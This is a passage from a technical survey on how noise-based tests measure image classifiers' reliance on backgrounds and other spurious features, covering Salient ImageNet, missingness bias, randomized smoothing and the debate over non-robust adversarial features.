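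The network in the third row would be a poor choice for anyone worried about backgrounds, even though it has the highest RFS. If its clean accuracy was 95%, noise on the background alone lowered its accuracy by 45 points. RFS compares two sensitivities and leaves out clean accuracy, so a network can have a high RFS and still depend heavily on the background. A report should give all three accuracies alongside RFS.

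### Differences between classes and designs

On average, the networks lost more accuracy from noise on the object than from noise on the background, but the results varied widely by class. To study single images, Moayeri and colleagues replaced accuracy in the formula with the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Ships and birds had low scores across networks of similar size, and in many of these images, noise on the background lowered this probability more than noise on the object did.

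RFS also depended on the network's design and training. It was lower for networks trained by comparing images with one another or with captions than for networks trained directly on labels. Adversarial training also lowered it in ResNets. Vision transformers that divided the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels had a lower RFS than those that used 16 × 16. DeiTs, which are transformers trained on ImageNet alone with heavy image augmentation, scored much lower than ordinary vision transformers. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the augmentation made DeiTs more sensitive to backgrounds, but the ordinary transformers had learned from a much larger collection of images, which could also explain the difference.

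RFS stayed about the same at all noise levels for ResNets but rose with σ for transformers, which sometimes scored below the ResNets at low noise levels. The ranking of the two designs can therefore depend on σ, and averaging over noise levels hides this. The average also includes very strong noise. At σ = 0.82, clipping turns more than half of mid-grey pixels pure black or white.

Moayeri and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM heat maps overlapped with the object masks. The overlap was similar for networks with very different RFS values, and four other ways of measuring it didn't separate the networks consistently either. The maps were more useful for identifying the unintended features. When the researchers sorted the images by how little of the heat map fell on the object, they found maps centred on water and coasts for ships and on twigs and branches for birds.

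### A revised test on all of ImageNet

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the masks to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 4,370 of 5,000 features to be core and 630 to be spurious. The enlarged dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, has more than a million masks.

The paper also criticises the way Singla and Feizi had calculated core and spurious accuracy.

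- The two accuracies came from different images, because an image counted only if it had the right kind of mask. In the enlarged dataset, 985 classes have a core feature but only 357 have a spurious one.
- The spurious masks were less reliable. Workers confirmed that the masks highlighted the same thing across many images for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones.
- Core and spurious masks could overlap, so noise meant for the background also fell on the object.

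The revised test uses only images with a core mask and treats everything outside that mask as spurious. Because the core masks often failed to cover the whole object, Singla and colleagues first enlarged them by about 30 pixels in every direction. This makes the background noise less likely to touch the object, but it also counts a wide band of background as core. A 60 × 60 pixel mask, for example, grows to 120 × 120, four times the area. In a photograph of a drake, the water right around the bird would count as core, and errors caused by noise there would be taken as evidence that the network relies on core features.

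They also adapted RFS to these masks by replacing a_bg with core accuracy and a_fg with spurious accuracy, and called the new measure relative core sensitivity (RCS). They tested 42 networks at σ = 0.25. RCS averaged 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers, so they concluded that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features. RCS was lowest for CLIP transformers that classified images by matching them to the written class names, with no further training. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict these results. For example, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by 0.4 points on clean images and by 9.2 points in core accuracy.

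The transformers scored low at σ = 0.25, although they did well under strong noise in the RIVAL10 study. A σ of 0.25 is close to the second-lowest level in that study, in the range where transformers sometimes scored below ResNets. The two studies also used different classes and masks. Together, they are better evidence about transformers at σ = 0.25 than about transformers in general.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, are more sceptical of the whole approach, although three of them had worked on the earlier tests. They object that noisy regions make an image unnatural, so a network's errors on it may not predict its errors on real photographs without the usual background. They also found the results too sensitive to the strength of the noise and to how the experimenter scales it. Finally, they think accuracy drops can't be compared across models, because some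 developers train with noise and others don't. RFS and RCS solve only part of this last problem, because they correct for noise tolerance that shows up in both regions but not for tolerance that a network learned for only one.

### Training with noise outside the object

Singla and colleagues trained networks to have that kind of tolerance. They added noise to everything outside the core mask in the training images, hoping that the network would learn to rely on the part left clean. When every batch contained noise, the networks adapted too closely to it and became less accurate on clean images, so the researchers left some randomly chosen batches clean. A second method penalised the network if small changes outside the core mask would affect its error. The table gives averages over four training runs of a ResNet-50.

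| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core mask | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Penalty outside the core mask | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Core accuracy rose by almost 12 points with both methods together. Noise alone added 7 points, but that figure is uncertain because the paper gives a spread of ±6.4 points for it. General tolerance of noise can't explain the gains, because accuracy with noise on the object did not rise.

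It is less clear that the networks stopped using unintended features. In training, the noise always fell outside the core region, so a network could have learned to ignore whatever is noisy. Such a network would do very well on core accuracy, which is also measured with noise outside the core region, but it could still use the pasture in a clean photograph. To test for this, the experimenter has to change the background in a way that training didn't include, such as swapping it for another one.

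*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) applies a similar idea without masks. The method converts each image into a short list of numbers and, during training, adds noise to each number in proportion to its correlation with the label. This relies on the assumption that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do.

An experimenter has to measure both regions to know whether a training method worked. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares training methods by how much a network's output changes when the spurious features or the core features are disturbed. The table shows its results for ordinary training and for Cert-R⁴, one of those methods. DecoyMNIST is a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. The numbers can be compared only within a row.

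| Dataset and training | Change from disturbing spurious features | Change from disturbing core features |
|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST, ordinary | 497 | 332 |
| DecoyMNIST, Cert-R⁴ | 0.93 | 39.4 |
| Plant, ordinary | 4,011 | 4,411 |
| Plant, Cert-R⁴ | 89.4 | 97.8 |

Sensitivity to the spurious features fell greatly on both datasets. On DecoyMNIST, the network went from being 1.5 times as sensitive to the spurious features as to the core ones to being about a fortieth as sensitive, so the method worked as intended. On the plant images, the ratio of spurious to core sensitivity stayed at 0.91, so the network had become less sensitive to both kinds of feature in the same proportion. Measuring only sensitivity to the spurious features would not have revealed this.

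### Noise or a blank fill

Instead of adding noise, researchers can paint the region black or grey, which removes the content rather than disturbing it. Singla and Feizi decided against black because networks are not trained on images with blacked-out regions, so an error might be caused by the unfamiliar black shape rather than the missing feature. They also preferred noise because their masks were imprecise, and an object is still recognisable if noise is added to it by mistake.

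There is good evidence that blacking out part of an image can itself affect a classifier's answer, a problem researchers call missingness bias. A convolutional network can't skip part of an image, so its filters also respond to the edges of the blacked-out area. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reproduces an example in which a network labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle" after researchers had blanked out scattered squares, leaving a pattern like a crossword grid. The book adds that replacing pixels with a fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information. For instance, an object painted grey still has its outline.

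Noise avoids only some of this. A network trained on clean photographs wasn't trained on patches of strong noise either, and the border between a noisy region and a clean one can also trace the object's outline. A convolutional network typically averages its last feature maps over all positions before computing the scores, so false responses from a noisy background mix with the true responses from the object. Noise on the background could therefore cause errors even in a network that learned nothing from backgrounds. This weakens Singla and colleagues' stated premise that noise on a region should have no effect if the model doesn't use the region's content.

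Vision transformers allow a cleaner test, because they process an image as a set of patches and the experimenter can leave some out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes this to avoid the bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which transformers still classified images correctly with patches left out, while a ResNet-50 given masked versions of the images chose plausible but wrong labels. Part of that difference may come from the networks themselves rather than from how the patches were removed.

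Retraining a convolutional network's last layer can show whether its errors come from missing information or from unfamiliar input. Moayeri and colleagues painted the backgrounds of RIVAL10 images grey and then trained a new final layer on them. If a network's errors had come only from a final layer that hadn't been trained on grey backgrounds, retraining should have removed them. Only the transformers reached high accuracy after retraining. The other networks' internal layers, which stayed fixed, apparently didn't provide enough usable information about the object once the background was grey, though they might have if they had been retrained too.

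Recent papers still fill in parts of the image. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) takes features and masks from Salient ImageNet, divides each image into 49 squares and replaces squares with ImageNet's average colour. Standardising turns this colour into zeros, so it is more neutral than black, but the squares still have edges. The paper searches for distracting regions whose effect on the class score changes sign depending on which other squares are visible. If such regions are common, disturbing one region while leaving the rest of the image clean does not fully measure that region's effect. *Corner Cases* (2025) removes the objects from ImageNet pictures and fills the gaps with plausible background. If a network still recognises the class afterwards, it can identify that class from the surroundings alone.

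No single replacement is neutral for every network. Once the masks exist, running the test with both noise and a fill takes little extra work, and a conclusion that holds for both is much safer.

### Regions of unequal size

Backgrounds are often larger than objects, so they often receive more noise in total at the same σ. Suppose the object covers a quarter of a 224 × 224 colour image. At σ = 0.1, the overall strength of the noise, calculated like ‖s‖ for a pattern, is about 19 on the object and 34 on the background. A larger drop from background noise might therefore be due only to the background's size.

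Moayeri and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same total noise strength in both regions and found nearly identical trends, except that the classes differed slightly less. Singla and Feizi also found similar trends in a comparable check. Region size is therefore unlikely to explain their main results.

Equal total strength can also make the comparison uneven. In the example, giving both regions a strength of 25 requires σ = 0.13 on the object but only 0.07 on the background, so the same small pattern would be almost twice as detectable in the background. Equal σ would make such patterns equally detectable, but the total disturbance would be larger in the background. The best solution is to report results for both choices, especially if they disagree.

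### Features that survive in every region

Some unintended features aren't confined to one part of an image. Singla and Feizi note that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which a heat map can't show as a region. A slight blur or a shift in brightness that differs between hospitals covers the whole image. Adding noise to only the object or only the background leaves such a cue readable in the other part, so the test can give a reassuring result even for a classifier that relies only on that cue.

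A cue with a clear location can also survive, because the noise is meant to leave the content recognisable. If 100 × 100 pixels of pasture differ from sand by 0.1 in the green channel, the difference has a strength of 10 and, at σ = 0.25, a d′ of 40. The ideal detector would never confuse pasture with sand. A cow classifier that had learned to handle noise could keep using the pasture and lose no accuracy.

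Single parts of an object are also hard to test because networks may well use a part but can usually recognise the object without it. When Moayeri and colleagues painted individual attributes grey, such as the wheels of a truck, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point. The largest average drop for any group of networks was about 3.5 points.

### What the network uses inside a region

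A drop in accuracy when noise is added to the water doesn't show whether the network was using the water's colour, its ripples or the line of the shore. Wang and colleagues replaced the noise with three changes that each remove mainly one kind of information. Removing the colour leaves texture and shape. Blurring destroys fine texture. Cutting the region into small squares and turning each by a random multiple of 90 degrees breaks up long edges and so disrupts the shape.

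They applied these changes to all 5,000 features, using 65 images for each, and kept changes to spurious features off the object. In an image of a European green lizard, the network's classification depended on the colour of the lizard's body. In a picture of a bookcase, it depended on the shape of the books, and the network classified the picture as "tobacco shop" after the squares were turned.

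In another picture, blurring a keyboard and desk improved the prediction. This can happen when a feature that is spurious for one class is core for another. Wang and colleagues found that this was true of 63.8% of the spurious features. Disturbing such a region can correct some predictions and spoil others, so the accuracy drop may be close to zero even though the region strongly affects the network's predictions. Counting the newly right and newly wrong images separately would reveal this.

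The two networks they compared, a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT, had similar sensitivities across features and changes, with a correlation of 0.72. Their sensitivities differed most for the turned squares, which often hurt the ResNet's performance but barely affected the transformer's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to transformers' unusual tolerance for rearranged patches, so a small drop from turning the squares is weak evidence that a transformer ignores shape.

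## Why surviving random noise does not mean surviving worst-case changes

In the earlier X-ray example, a classifier that used only a patch of 50 × 50 pixels made about 3 errors in 10 million under noise at σ = 0.1. Someone who knows about the patch can make it fail on every image by darkening the patch by slightly more than 0.01 in images with a fracture and brightening it by the same amount in images without one. That is about three grey levels per pixel, roughly a tenth of the typical change from the noise.

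The noise does little harm because its values mostly cancel out. The average of 2,500 independent random values has a standard deviation of 0.1 / √2,500 = 0.002, so a noise-driven shift of 0.01 in the patch's average brightness would be a five-standard-deviation event. The chosen change doesn't cancel out because it moves every pixel of the patch in the same direction.

### Why random noise misses the nearest error

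An image is a point with one coordinate for each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has 3,072 coordinates. The distance between two images is the strength ‖s‖ of the pattern s obtained by subtracting one from the other.

Only one direction leads straight from a correctly classified image to the closest point where the classifier gives a wrong answer. Gaussian noise moves the image by about σ in that direction, but also by about σ in every other direction. For an image with n values, the total distance moved is about σ√n, so only about one part in √n of the movement lies along the line to the error. That is one part in 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and one in 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Half the time, this movement is away from the error.

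For a linear classifier, the error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest error exactly. Ford and colleagues write it as

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, and μ is the share of noisy copies of that image that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. The formula comes from solving the earlier expression Φ(m/σ) for the margin m. If σ is 0.1 and μ is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and d = 0.23.

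The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, but it does determine how far away a typical noisy image is.

| Values per image | Typical distance to a noisy image, σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error, μ = 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 × 3) | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

In the largest image, the classifier gets 99% of noisy copies right at a distance of 38.8, although there is an error 167 times closer, at about 0.23. Spread evenly over all the values, a change of that size would alter each value by about 0.15 of a grey level in this image and about one grey level in a CIFAR-10 image.

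Lowering the error rate under noise increases this distance only slowly. At σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.31 when the classifier misclassifies one noisy copy in 1,000, and 0.48 when it misclassifies one in a million. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, where the noise nearly hides a photograph, a linear classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to have no error within a distance of 5.

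The relationship was known before Ford and colleagues' paper. They credit the observation about linear classifiers to Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016). Szegedy and colleagues had already drawn attention to adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014).

### How closely real networks follow the formula

A neural network isn't linear, so Ford and colleagues measured both sides of the formula separately. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of its noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, to search for the nearest misclassified input. PGD calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error, takes a small step in the most harmful direction, and repeats this while keeping the total change within a set limit.

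They did this for ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Most results lay close to the line for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than the formula gives. The measured distances are only upper limits, because PGD can miss a closer error.

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not surprisingly close to clean images, given how often networks fail under noise. This conclusion is about typical images, and a single image can be quite different. With noise at σ = 0.08, the network classified one ImageNet photograph of a panda as "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. According to the formula, the nearest such error should be about 0.25 away, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.19. But an attack that allowed any wrong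 label found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri" (a kind of lemur). If the boundary there were flat, the same noise would push the image across it 38% of the time.

### What the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds

Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier. A linear classifier reaches this limit exactly, so no other classifier with the same error rate can have a larger median distance.

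Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy. For all five networks, the distances from the copies to the errors they found were close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors further from the noisy images mainly by reducing the number of errors under noise.

The inequality doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land beyond 5.71, so μ is 1%. Half of the noisy copies are within about 0.17 of an error, which satisfies the inequality's limit of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error.

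The error rate under noise doesn't guarantee any safe distance, because it only sets an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. A network could have a tiny pocket of errors 0.05 from the clean image, and noisy images would almost never land in it. A low error rate under noise is therefore necessary for noisy images to be safe from small chosen changes, but it isn't enough to make any image safe.

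### What 1,000 noisy copies can show

An experimenter who tests 1,000 noisy copies of an image and sees no error can conclude with 95% confidence that μ is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero. An error rate of 0.3% would produce 1,000 correct answers in a row only about 5% of the time. For a linear classifier at σ = 0.1, this means the nearest error is at least 0.275 away. Testing 100,000 copies without an error would raise that distance only to about 0.40.

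For a neural network, the same 1,000 correct answers give no lower limit on the distance to the nearest error, because the random samples could easily have missed a small region of errors.

Most noise tests use few draws per image, so they can miss even errors that aren't especially rare. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise and tested it on images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in 1,000. For an image with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000, ten draws would produce no errors 99% of the time, and even 1,000 draws would produce none 37% of the time.

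### A guarantee for a classifier that votes

Random noise can provide a guarantee, but for a different classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds this classifier from any existing one. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies with random Gaussian noise added, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

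If the original classifier gives one label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change to the image with strength below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. When the probability p₂ of the second most common label is also known, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which can give a larger radius.

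Cohen and colleagues base their proof on the original classifier that loses the most votes when an attacker shifts the image by δ. They show that, among all classifiers that choose the label on a share p of the noisy copies of the unshifted image, this is a linear one with its boundary at right angles to δ. Its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the label keeps its majority with every other such classifier too.

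This works because a small region of errors near the clean image hardly changes the vote. The original network could give a wrong answer at a distance of 0.05, but most of the noisy copies would still land outside that region. At σ = 0.1, the 1,000 correct answers guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the ideal vote is stable up to a distance of 0.275, although they guarantee nothing about the original network. In practice, nobody can calculate a network's exact vote shares, so both the vote and its radius are estimated from samples and hold only with high probability.

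The guarantee lowers accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' approximate results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each distance. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the voting classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that extends to at least that distance.

| Distance | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
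| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A change of strength 1.0 could alter 100 pixels by 25 grey levels each or 1,000 pixels by 8, so these guarantees cover only small changes.

They also don't show which features the classifier uses. If the original classifier is linear, the vote always agrees with it and R equals its margin. The X-ray classifier that used only the patch would therefore have a certified distance of 0.5, higher than the 0.15 for the one that used only the fracture, so the shortcut would rank higher, as it did in the noise test.

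### Predictive patterns that small changes can reverse

Adversarial examples may reveal whether a network has learned unintended features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples work by reversing patterns that do predict the label.

In their definition, a feature f is any rule that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning it predicts the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition, so it helps on ordinary images but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

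Non-robust features differ from unintended features because the definition of a non-robust feature doesn't depend on what the label means. A green pasture can be a very robust feature even though it is unintended. The fine texture of an animal's fur is part of the animal, but it may be non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from such features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
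2. They chose a new class for every training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one.
3. They altered each image until the network assigned it to the new class, with a total strength of at most 0.5. Spread evenly, this is just over two grey levels per value.
4. They labelled the altered image with the new class. To a person, the result looks like an unaltered photograph with the wrong label.
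5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

They repeated this with a strength limit of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs and birds.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
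| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the dataset with nine groups if those groups were equally common. The last row is the most striking because, under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images goes with the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible object would do worse than guessing on the original test. The networks did better, so they must have learned something from the small alterations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

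Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and changed it until it produced the same activations as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. An ordinary network trained on these rebuilt images classified 85.4% of clean test images correctly, and 48.2% after an attack with strength 0.25. With ordinary training on the original images, these figures were 95.3% and 4.5%. Changing the training data had made the network much more robust without any attacks during its training.

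*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medicine. It describes non-robust features as noise-like patterns that people generally can't recognise, and compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on organ scans. The areas that influenced the adversarially trained network's predictions made more anatomical sense than those that influenced the ordinary network's.

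### The dispute over these patterns

Several researchers published objections in 2019, and the original team answered them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't involve predictive features. He attacked one network while requiring that ten others, trained on the same task, still recognise the true class. One version of the attack fooled the target network 99.3% of the time, but a newly trained network made the same mistake on only 1.7% of the images. With standard PGD, the figures were 99.9% and 82.5%.

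Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. Networks trained on PGD images got 33.2% of the original test images right, while networks trained on his images got only 2.8%. The latter had learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels. He concluded that the method of attack determines whether an adversarial example contains a feature or exploits a flaw in one network.

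Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern to find. Its images were all black or all white (−1 or +1 at every pixel), with random pixel noise of up to 0.1 and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels too. A deliberately chosen change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image, although those images already contained random noise up to ten times as large. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

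Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, also argued that when the new labels are random, a small alteration can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, such as its typical colour, and a network could learn from that feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this explains a small amount of the accuracy with random labels. It can't easily explain the result with the fixed rule, where the robust features are paired with the wrong label.

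In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh pointed out that the formal definition also covers an artificial mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition is too broad, but replied that such mixtures would have made the fixed-rule experiment fail. An attack would reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the results would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

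In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) narrowed the original claim. They argued that some adversarial examples depend on useful features, so removing flaws from networks would not remove them all. They had not meant that adversarial examples can never be flaws, or that the dataset is their only cause. The fixed-rule experiment supports the narrower claim well, and Nakkiran's results are compatible with it.

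Later papers have mostly kept both kinds of adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of a particular set of network weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause in its title. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

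*Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features can mislead an ordinary network without any attack. It identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to these features. If that is right, features that raise average accuracy can also cause mistakes on unaltered images. The paper also cites a 2023 argument that such features are shortcuts specific to supervised training (learning from labelled examples) and are not useful to networks trained in other ways.

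### Why such patterns can pass a noise test

A pattern can stay readable under random noise even if an attacker can easily reverse it. Suppose a linear classifier uses one pattern in CIFAR-10 images and has a margin of 0.4. An attacker who can change each image by up to 0.5, the limit in the relabelling experiment, can always reverse the classifier's answer. Random noise with σ = 0.1 reverses it with probability Φ(−4), or about 3 times in 100,000.

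For larger images, researchers usually allow stronger attacks, which widens the gap. Under the attack limit of 3 used for Restricted ImageNet, a pattern with a margin of 2 counts as non-robust. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.38, the strongest level in ImageNet-C, would reverse that pattern less than once in 10 million draws. Noise weak enough for people to still recognize the images would not reveal that the classifier depends on the pattern.

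Patterns that are individually too faint to survive noise can be reliable together. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 100 separate patterns, each with a margin of 0.1. At σ = 0.1, noise reverses any single pattern 16% of the time. But it pushes some patterns one way and some the other, while the margins combine to 0.1 × √100 = 1.0, ten times the noise level, so the total is practically never wrong. An attacker can reverse the total by pushing all 100 patterns the same way by slightly more than 0.1 each, which takes a change of strength just over 1.0. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image, that is less than five grey levels per value.

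These calculations assume that the classifier reads its patterns as well as possible. An ordinary network doesn't, so noise may well disturb the patterns it uses more than calculated. Ilyas and colleagues expect noise during training to affect non-robust features disproportionately and so discourage a network from relying on them. Engstrom and colleagues say that weakness to noise can be a sign of such reliance, but that researchers more often attribute it to a flaw in the network, such as small margins. A large accuracy drop under noise is therefore some evidence that a network uses non-robust features, though it has other possible causes, and a small drop is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use them.

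### When both kinds of robustness improve together

Ford and colleagues make a reasonable case that random and worst-case robustness are related. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, noise augmentation and adversarial training both raised the noise level a network could tolerate and increased the distance to the nearest errors. Noise augmentation had the larger effect on noise tolerance but the smaller effect on distance.

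They also tested several published defences for ImageNet that other researchers had already broken. These defences made errors harder for attacks like PGD to find, without removing them. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have been an easy way to spot the problem. If a defence is supposed to move errors further from the original images but leaves accuracy under noise unchanged, something is probably wrong with the claim.

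This link does not always hold. Ford and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had been adversarially trained to withstand small worst-case changes to every pixel. Under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it got 78.2% of the digits right, while an ordinary network got 96.9%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to convert each pixel to black or white first, which removes small changes but not large random ones. Its decision boundary is then far from flat, so the linear formula no longer applies.

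In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found a case in which training with noise protected a network very well against deliberately chosen changes. They generated 60 × 60 pixel greyscale drawings of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to decide whether each curve crosses itself. A program calculated the correct labels, and the network trained on 66 million images without repeats. It reached 98.75% accuracy on new drawings from the same generator and 98.72% on drawings from a different one.

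| Training | Accuracy after an attack with strength 0.15 |
|---|---|
| Clean drawings | 12.86% |
| Drawings with noise, σ = 0.08 | 92.84% |

The attack is very hard to see. The noise in training moved a typical drawing by 4.8, or 32 times as far.

Kindermans and Staats explain the result by noting that their program could never have drawn most of the successful attacks on the first network, so training had not determined how the network should classify them. When they instead altered the numbers that generate a curve and recalculated the correct label, accuracy was still 94.8% under the most effective attack. Training with noise gave the network labelled examples all around each clean drawing, which covered the small attacks as well. Most of the remaining errors, which the paper's title calls excusable, were on curves that almost cross or barely cross, and people also find these hard.

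It is also risky to treat weakness to attacks as proof of a shortcut, as the first network's failure shows. The network had learned from a huge set of correctly labelled drawings and did equally well on curves from another generator, yet an attack that people can hardly see made it misclassify most images. Kindermans and Staats don't rule out non-robust features in their drawings, since some attacks still worked after training with noise.

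Kindermans and Staats give reasons to doubt that their result would carry over to photographs. Ford and colleagues had much less success with the same kind of training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have fewer images and less reliable labels. Larger images also make the task harder. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the drawings, and the strength of the attack to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy after the attack fell to 88.52%. Even the noise-trained networks did far worse against worst-case changes than against random noise of the same strength.

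## Whether models that tolerate noise rely less on unintended features

Noise tolerance is an unreliable sign that a network uses the intended features, because the networks that cope best with noise don't always rely least on backgrounds and other unintended features. Researchers have compared the two properties across several training methods. Some methods seem to improve both, some improve one without the other, and adversarial training often makes a network more dependent on backgrounds.

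### A training method that weakened a planted shortcut

In *White Paper Assistance*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2021) argue that tolerating noise is linked to relying less on unintended features. Between rounds of ordinary training, they show the network plain white images and train it to give every class the same probability. A white image belongs to no class, so if the network gives some classes a higher probability than others, they take this as a sign that some pattern dominates its predictions.

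They tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a planted shortcut. They put a black 4 × 4 pixel square in the top left corner of every picture of an apple, in both the training and the test set. They then put the same square on the test pictures of the other 99 classes. A network that has learned to answer "apple" whenever it detects the square should misclassify many of these pictures.

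| Training | Accuracy, square on apples only | Accuracy, square on the other 99 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| White Paper Assistance | 66.8% | 46.9% |
| Spectral decoupling (a rival method) | 63.4% | 7.8% |

White Paper Assistance helped, but the network still lost about 20 points when the square moved, compared with 22.5 for the ordinary network. Spectral decoupling slightly raised accuracy on the first test but did very badly on the second, so a method can improve ordinary test accuracy while making a network rely much more on a shortcut.

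Cheng and colleagues also tested their method on degraded photographs from a reduced version of ImageNet. The error rate fell for all 15 kinds of degradation, including from 83.2% to 82.1% for Gaussian noise. They took this as a sign that the method reduces excessive reliance on shortcuts.

That inference is weak, because the network also got better on clean images. Its accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.4% on clean images and from 16.8% to 17.9% under Gaussian noise. The accuracy drop grew from 45.5 to 46.5 points, which would imply that the method had made shortcuts worse if the drop measured them. Averaged over all 15 degradations, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, hardly more than the 2.1 points on clean images. The planted square is much better evidence than the noise results.

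### Shape, texture and stylised photographs

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made a better-known argument for the link in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings, which left the outlines of objects mostly intact but made texture nearly useless for telling classes apart. Networks trained on these images relied more on shape and also coped better with noise and other degradations. Researchers commonly concluded that relying on shape makes a network robust.

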